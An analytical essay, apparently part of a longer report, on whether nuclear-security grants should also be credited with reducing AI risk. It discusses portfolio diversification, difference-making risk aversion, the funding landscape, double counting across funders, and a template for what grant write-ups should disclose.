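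So far we have assumed that each programme works and that the only uncertainty is about AI risk. Now suppose each has an independent 50% chance of working and does twice as much good if it does. The averages stay the same, but the chances of a poor result change.

| Choice | Chance of no benefit | Chance of at least half a unit |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear programme | 50% | 50% |
| AI programme | 50% | 25% |
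| Dual-benefit measure | 50% | 50% |
| Even split | 25% | 62.5% |

The dual-benefit measure hedges against being wrong about which risk matters. It has a 50% chance of delivering at least half a unit, compared with 25% for the AI programme, which achieves very little if AI risk is small. But it is no better than a specialist programme at avoiding complete failure, because the funder could still lose both benefits if one call goes unanswered.

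To guard against that, the funder needs a second programme that can succeed even if the first fails. Two half-size dual-benefit measures that succeeded or failed independently would have a 75% chance of delivering at least half a unit.

Founders Pledge recommends a stricter standard that it calls *robust diversification*. It has two parts:

1. **Combine strategies whose uncertainties are negatively correlated.** If one disappoints, another is then more likely to do well.
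2. **Favour strategies that work in the worst worlds.** The damage from a nuclear war probably grows faster than the size of the war, so preventing the largest wars matters most. In practice, this means paying for ways to limit a war after deterrence has failed.

The invented channel does poorly on both. Pairing it with another diplomatic project, such as joint research on verification, would add little protection, because a collapse in relations between Washington and Beijing could ruin both projects. Resilient foods or better security at American AI companies would be better partners, because they would still work after such a collapse. The channel works by making crises rarer, so in the example it does nothing to limit a nuclear war that has already begun.

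A funder can easily hide this problem by accident. Rethink Priorities' Portfolio Builder, a companion to the Moral Parliament Tool, finds the best way to divide a budget for a given attitude to risk. Users can enter three projects of their own, but the calculation treats the projects' outcomes as independent. If a funder entered the channel's nuclear and AI benefits as separate projects, one programme would look like a diversified portfolio.

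### Wanting to be sure of making a difference

Some funders care about reducing the chance of complete failure for its own sake. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) describes a donor choosing between two health charities, each with a 50% chance of doing no good in the long run. One charity is slightly better on average, so giving it all the money has the highest expected value. Many people would still prefer to split the money, which cuts the chance of achieving nothing from 50% to perhaps 25%.

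They call this preference *difference-making risk aversion*. It means accepting less good on average in return for more certainty about one's own effect, and it can change the choice in the invented example. One way to model it is to score each result by its cube root, so that eight times as much good counts only twice as much.

If programmes never fail, a funder who scores results this way chooses the dual-benefit measure, which averages 1.39, compared with 1.31 for the AI programme and 1.29 for the even split. If each programme has a 50% chance of failing, the even split comes first with 0.98, ahead of 0.88 for the dual-benefit measure and 0.82 for the AI programme. Risk aversion therefore supports the dual-benefit measure only when the main doubt is about the size of AI risk, and supports the even split when the main doubt is whether programmes work.

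Greaves and colleagues argue that this kind of risk aversion is inconsistent with caring only about how well the world goes. Suppose a coin toss decides how good the world will be. If a donor does nothing, the world's value is 10 on heads and 0 on tails. Action A raises these values to 20 and 10. Action B leaves heads at 10 and raises tails to 22. B is better for the world because it gives an even chance of 10 or 22, while A gives an even chance of 10 or 20. But A always adds 10, while B adds either 0 or 22, so a donor who is sufficiently afraid of making no difference will choose A.

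The same fear can make a group of donors do worse. In another of their examples, two donors can each either save two lives for certain while causing a small harm, or take a gamble that saves four lives or none. The gambles are linked so that exactly one succeeds. If both donors gamble, they save four lives. If both play safe, they also save four lives but cause the harm twice.

Defenders of difference-making can reply that people usually know more about their own effects than about the state of the whole world, so trying to be reasonably sure of doing some good may be a sensible rule of thumb. They might also value being the actual cause of an improvement. Neither reply does much to support a crisis channel. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Greaves said that anyone who wants to be fairly sure of making a difference shouldn't work on extinction risk at all, because the chance that their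 contribution decides the outcome is minuscule. On the invented figures, the channel programme lowers the chance of either catastrophe by about 1 in 8,000, and a funder who can't accept those odds would do better to buy malaria nets.

Under one set of assumptions, the Portfolio Builder put the whole budget into reducing existential risk when it maximised expected value. With the same assumptions and a moderate aversion to making no difference, it split the whole budget between global health and animal welfare.

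Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization* raises the question of whether a project makes a difference only if it prevents a catastrophe that would have happened, or also if it makes one less likely. The channel almost certainly makes no difference on the stricter definition, but on the looser one it does whenever officials learn to use it properly, which is far more likely. A funder who applies the stricter definition to a rival programme and the looser one to the channel will unfairly favour the channel.

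A funder may instead be risk averse about the world as a whole, which can lead to a different choice. Giving extra weight to the worst futures may strengthen the case for working on catastrophic risks, although Greaves and colleagues say the effect can go either way. In the invented example, the future is in more danger if AI risk is large, so this funder would probably give that case extra weight and choose the AI programme.

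For a funder who cares more about the outcome than about their own part in it, the portfolio that matters is everything that all funders support together. One foundation can spend its whole budget on one programme and the overall portfolio can still be diversified, if others fund different programmes. The Portfolio Builder suggests estimating the best division of money for a whole community of donors, comparing it with what they fund now, and giving where the gap is largest. The channel covers both risks, but it adds little diversity if other donors already fund plenty of work on nuclear crises and AI incidents. A small grant for exercises that combine the two could add more than either specialist programme if nobody is funding such exercises.

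## How nuclear-security funders have used AI benefits to justify grants

Nuclear-security funders often write about AI, but mostly as something that could contribute to nuclear war. Preventing such a war reduces only nuclear risk, so it doesn't count as a separate AI benefit. One funder, Founders Pledge, also argues that better communication between the great powers could reduce the danger from AI itself. None of the grant descriptions discussed below estimates how large that reduction would be.

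### A small field that lost a major funder

*The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma 2022) put private giving on nuclear issues at about $47 million a year. About $15 million of that came from the MacArthur Foundation, which announced in 2021 that it would leave the field. Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding* gives a higher figure for MacArthur, around $20 million a year from 2015.

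The reason MacArthur gave for ending its nuclear grants was unrelated to AI. In 2015 it had aimed to end production of weapons-usable nuclear material and eliminate the stockpiles by 2025. The Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks* reports that MacArthur's board decided there was "no longer a line of sight" to that goal, despite significant evidence of its grantees' achievements. MacArthur promised $30 million in final grants over three years. John Tierney, director of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, wrote that the center lost its largest grant, worth $335,000 a year.

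Founders Pledge expected about $30 million a year in nuclear-security funding after MacArthur left, while Toma expected about $42 million. Toma's estimate is higher mostly because it includes the $10 million a year that Longview Philanthropy, a newer funder, planned to give. Subtracting MacArthur's money without adding Longview's makes the field look more neglected than it was.

The decline may also have begun earlier. The forecasting question *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues* gives totals of $83.7 million for 2018 and $27.2 million for 2021, citing the funding database that Toma used. The question is a weak source, though, and recent totals can be too low if funders report their grants late.

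In April 2025 the Carnegie Corporation of New York, Longview, Founders Pledge and PAX sapiens launched a consortium with $10.2 million to give away over two years (Axios, *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks*, 2025). Its first round drew nearly 500 applications and funded 12 projects for $5.44 million (Carnegie Corporation of New York, *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards*, 2026). The promising proposals would have cost more than $68 million (Longview Philanthropy, *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund*).

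Carnegie announced its own grants, in *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2026), on the same day the consortium announced those awards. The two announcements together cover about $10.7 million. Adding their totals gives about $13.7 million, but that counts Carnegie's share of eight consortium projects, about $3 million in all, twice. The $10.7 million covers only some of the field's funders and isn't a total for the year.

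AI safety has access to much richer donors than nuclear security does. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, the main donors behind Coefficient Giving, gave more than $600 million across all their causes in fiscal 2025, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*. The largest share of their giving has gone to global health, but they have backed AI safety for about a decade. A nuclear organisation that is short of money therefore has an incentive to describe its work as useful for AI safety.

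### What the funders say about AI

Longview presents AI as a threat to nuclear stability. Its nuclear fund supports research on how AI-enabled targeting and other new military technologies affect escalation and command systems, especially research involving both AI and nuclear weapons. Longview also funds work on AI in nuclear command and control, described in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and NC3 Initiative Enters Phase 2*. That project's design reflects AI by bringing military officials and technologists together, but its intended benefit is a lower chance of nuclear war.

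Carnegie takes a similar approach. It gave the same institute $400,000 for a training programme meant to close the knowledge gap between nuclear policy and AI. Mishra's *On the Ground in Silicon Valley* describes the first group's five days in the Bay Area in July 2026. In an earlier round, Carnegie gave $500,000 to the Arms Control Association and two partners, one of them an AI risk management centre, for safety recommendations on AI in nuclear operations. The Global Challenges Foundation, the consortium's newest member, also mentions military uses of AI among the risks it wants to reduce, in *GCF joins Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers*.

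Founders Pledge comes closest to claiming both nuclear and AI benefits. Its *2025 Impact Report* on the Global Catastrophic Risks Fund argues that great-power rivalry threatens the international cooperation that every potentially catastrophic challenge requires. Christian Ruhl, who helped run the fund, applied this shared-cause argument to hotlines in a Lawfare article. He wrote that the most advanced civilian AI systems may also pose catastrophic risks, that prevention will sometimes fail, and that crisis communications could then help governments respond.

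Yet Founders Pledge also funds talks on AI directly, so it doesn't rely on nuclear talks to produce the AI benefit. In 2025 it gave $200,000 to INHR for US–Chinese expert talks on advanced AI and on AI and biosecurity, and $140,000 to the Institute for Security and Technology to plan US–China talks on artificial general intelligence. The case for nuclear grants in its guide to nuclear philanthropy doesn't depend on an AI benefit either. The guide discusses AI because it could undermine or strengthen nuclear stability.

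The Future of Life Institute has paid for work on several AI dangers at once. It gave the Federation of American Scientists $1.5 million for an 18-month project on AI's implications for nuclear deterrence, bioengineering, autonomous weapons and cybersecurity, according to *FAS Receives $1.5 Million Grant on The Artificial Intelligence / Global Risk Nexus* (2024). AI is the subject of the whole grant, and the project held separate roundtables on its different parts. The Federation of American Scientists says that AI has "supercharged" the threat of nuclear weapons. Its account of the project lists the roundtables, a final report and a gala for more than 200 people, but no decision that a government made differently as a result. (The institute also pays for purely nuclear work. In 2022 it announced a $3 million programme of research on the effects of nuclear war.)

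Coefficient Giving's position is less clear. In the comments on the 2024 forum post *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape*, a reader asked why the funder wasn't doing more on nuclear security when it could double the field's funding at little cost to itself. The post's author, an outsider to the organization, guessed that AI safety and biosecurity were still more pressing, and that small grants in an unfamiliar field would take up staff time better spent on larger ones.

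| Funder | Does it present lower AI risk as a reason for nuclear grants? | Does it quantify the effect? | Does the design of its grants reflect AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders Pledge | Yes, for diplomacy and hotlines | No | Yes, mostly through separate AI talks |
| Longview Philanthropy | No, it presents AI as a threat to nuclear stability | No | Yes, in work on nuclear command |
| Carnegie | No, for the same reason | No | Yes, in training and safety recommendations |
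| Future of Life Institute | Partly, through work on AI's effect on several risks | No | Yes, AI is the subject of the $1.5 million grant |
| Coefficient Giving | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

The answers apply to the grants and funds described here. Any of these organisations may have made estimates that it keeps private.

### Do nuclear grants make AI safer?

Thomson and Ingram argue that nuclear diplomacy could lead to agreements on AI. They say that security officials in the great powers already know how to discuss nuclear weapons and are more confident about their interests there than on AI. Major progress would also require only Washington, Beijing and Moscow to agree. In 2023 they doubted that the great powers would find it easier to regulate their AI race than their nuclear one.

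Events have not followed that order. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026 with no successor under negotiation. The United States and China announced their AI-incident channel that September, two months before the leaders of all three countries agreed to a dialogue on nuclear risks. A few months of diplomacy can't settle the question, and military talks on crisis communications may have helped the AI talks. But the two governments evidently didn't need a new nuclear treaty before discussing AI.

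Thomson and Ingram also want governments to insulate nuclear arms control from the rest of their rivalry. This could protect the talks, but the better the insulation works, the harder it is to see how progress would spread to AI. They also have a stake in the argument, since Thomson's network was one of the projects they suggested funding. They say the network can document its leading role among non-governmental groups in a January 2022 joint statement by five nuclear powers. Russia invaded Ukraine the next month, so influence over a statement is poor evidence of lower risk.

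According to Toma, Carl Robichaud, who runs Longview's nuclear programme, thinks leaders who had been through a nuclear war would do anything to feel safe, and might rely on AI in ways that make it more likely to pursue goals nobody intended. If he is right, preventing a nuclear war would also reduce AI risk, even if the grant had nothing to do with AI. But a war could also set AI development back by decades, and he doesn't estimate which effect is larger.

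Some people in effective altruism value nuclear work as training for AI work. Researchers who study arms races and treaties might later apply what they learned to AI, and the contacts and credibility they gain could help them reach senior officials. But cybersecurity, or AI policy itself, might train the same people better. A funder with this goal should choose projects for what they teach and count them as spending on AI. Founders Pledge's $100,000 grant to the Arms Control Negotiation Academy fits that description because it pays to add advanced AI to a course for arms-control experts.

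Vasco Grilo, by contrast, estimates that the risk of extinction from nuclear war is very low, so he advises donors who want to prevent extinction or improve the long-term future to fund work on AI risk directly. For donors who want to stay in the nuclear field, he suggests Longview's nuclear fund. His advice is less persuasive for a donor who expects a nuclear war to do lasting damage without killing everyone, or who considers only people alive now.

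The disagreement is mostly about how much a nuclear grant improves AI safety per dollar, compared with an AI grant. Neither side offers a measured effect. Grilo's side has the easier case because a donor who wants safer AI can fund that directly, while the other side has to show that nuclear grants are a worthwhile indirect way to achieve it.

### One label for several risks

Funders increasingly group nuclear war, AI and pandemics together as "global catastrophic risks". A commenter on the 2024 forum post objected that events and articles with that label are often mainly about one topic, and thought that both the main cause and the smaller ones would get more relevant attention if kept separate. The post was an example, since another reader counted only three points in it that weren't about AI. Its author estimated that at least 60% of effective altruism's resources for catastrophic risks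 went to AI safety or problems that follow from AI.

The Founders Pledge fund gave about $1.68 million to ten projects in 2025. Three mainly nuclear projects received $690,000 (41%), six projects on AI or on AI and biology received $890,000 (53%), and the negotiators' course received the remaining $100,000. A donor who gave because of nuclear war therefore paid for more AI work than nuclear work, but some of the nuclear projects might have received no money without the shared fund.

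Founders Pledge defends its mixed approach by arguing that narrow funds miss opportunities that fall between them. Longview, by contrast, is closing a mixed fund that covered several emerging technologies and had granted more than $3.5 million since 2022, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund*. Its separate nuclear fund continues.

A single label also makes double counting easier. If a fund reports one result for "catastrophic risk", readers can't tell whether it counted AI-triggered nuclear war once or twice.

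### Two grants examined

The real grant most like the invented channel programme went to Inter Mediate, which arranges unofficial diplomacy. The organisation received $440,000 to strengthen crisis channels between four pairs of countries: the United States and China, India and Pakistan, India and China, and the United States and North Korea.

**Overlap.** The published descriptions claim only nuclear benefits, so there is nothing to count twice.

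None of the grant descriptions mentions a link to AI. The US–China channel might reduce AI risk by preventing a crisis that would have made both governments rush their AI projects. The India–Pakistan channel seems unlikely to do much to slow a race between American and Chinese companies. An analyst adding an AI benefit should therefore apply it only to the US–China part of the grant, not to all $440,000.

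Founders Pledge also funded a project aimed only at AI risk, a $140,000 plan for US–China talks on advanced AI. It doesn't publish a comparison of how much this grant and its grants addressing both risks were likely to reduce either risk.

Carnegie paid $400,000 toward the project and Founders Pledge paid $40,000. Both disclose their contributions, and Founders Pledge notes that consortium members shared the cost. But the project appears among the consortium's 12 awards, Carnegie's 20 and Founders Pledge's ten, so a reader who added up the lists would count it three times.

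The effect of Founders Pledge's contribution depends on what Carnegie would have done without it. Consortium members keep full control of their own decisions, according to Open Nuclear Network's *PAX sapiens joins new philanthropic consortium to reduce nuclear risks*. If Carnegie would have paid the last $40,000 itself, Founders Pledge in effect funded whatever Carnegie did with the money it saved, probably another nuclear project. If the work would have been scaled back, Founders Pledge funded the part that would have been lost. The public record doesn't show which would have happened, and neither would a Shapley share, which only divides credit among the funders.

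Founders Pledge can more plausibly claim that its $400,000 grant for research on ending a nuclear war made a difference, because it developed the proposal with Jeffrey Lewis of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. The proposal grew out of Ruhl's research. The grant follows the fund's principle of "robust diversification", because it could still help after deterrence has failed.

The project also covers the possible effects of advanced AI agents and AI-assisted negotiation. If an AI tool helped two governments agree to a ceasefire, it would limit a nuclear war but wouldn't make AI safer. Claiming an AI-safety benefit would require an argument like Robichaud's, that a shorter war would leave leaders less desperate and less willing to trust unsafe systems. Founders Pledge doesn't make that argument for the grant.

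The most useful comparison is with another nuclear project, such as one that prevents crises. No published figure allows this comparison, but a funder can work out what the grant would have to achieve. At the running example's limit of $50 million per basis point, the $400,000 grant would have to save 0.008 basis points. The example's invented inputs put the expected loss from nuclear war at 44 basis points, so the research would need to reduce that loss by about one part in 5,500. Specialists could usefully debate whether it would.

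Even this calculation can't be done for the Federation of American Scientists' project, because the public descriptions don't divide the $1.5 million among nuclear weapons, biology, cybersecurity and military AI.

### What a grant write-up should disclose

The consortium's application form already covers much of what a reader needs. The Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Second Call for Proposals* (2026) asks which nuclear risk a project addresses, whose behaviour it would change, and how it differs from existing work. Applicants who want to improve monitoring must also explain why more transparency wouldn't increase nuclear risk. The form doesn't ask how large the effect would be, whether the project would raise or lower other risks, or what would happen without the grant. The consortium expected to decide on this second round in late autumn or winter 2026, so its members could still include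 this information when they describe the winners.

Funders can explain even small grants more fully. Founders Pledge's *Explaining a small PPF grant on nuclear security* publicly explains the $2,000 grant that paid for Toma's analysis.

The template below uses the channel programme as its example. All the programme's figures are invented.

| What to disclose | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Main purpose and any co-benefit | Fewer US–China military crises; possibly a lower risk of AI catastrophe |
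| How the funder classifies overlapping scenarios | A nuclear war that an AI system triggers counts only as nuclear war |
| Who would act differently | Officials in both capitals, who would answer calls and explain military alerts |
| Each benefit separately, with a range | Nuclear: 0.08 basis points. AI: 0 to 0.60. Together, after overlap: 0.08 to 0.67 |
| Evidence for each benefit | Nuclear: expert opinion and past crises. AI: a plausible argument with no measurements |
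| What would happen without the grant | The governments may build their own AI-incident channel, which would reduce the benefit |
| Possible harms | Leaders may take more risks because they expect to talk their way out |
| Best single-purpose alternative | A direct AI project with the same AI benefit, if it costs less than about $9 million |
| Other co-benefits the applicant considered | The full list, including those the applicant dropped |
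| Who else is paying, and the shared result | $4 million from a nuclear fund and $6 million from an AI fund, for one total of up to 0.67 basis points |
| An early sign of failure | Officials don't answer test calls within an hour |
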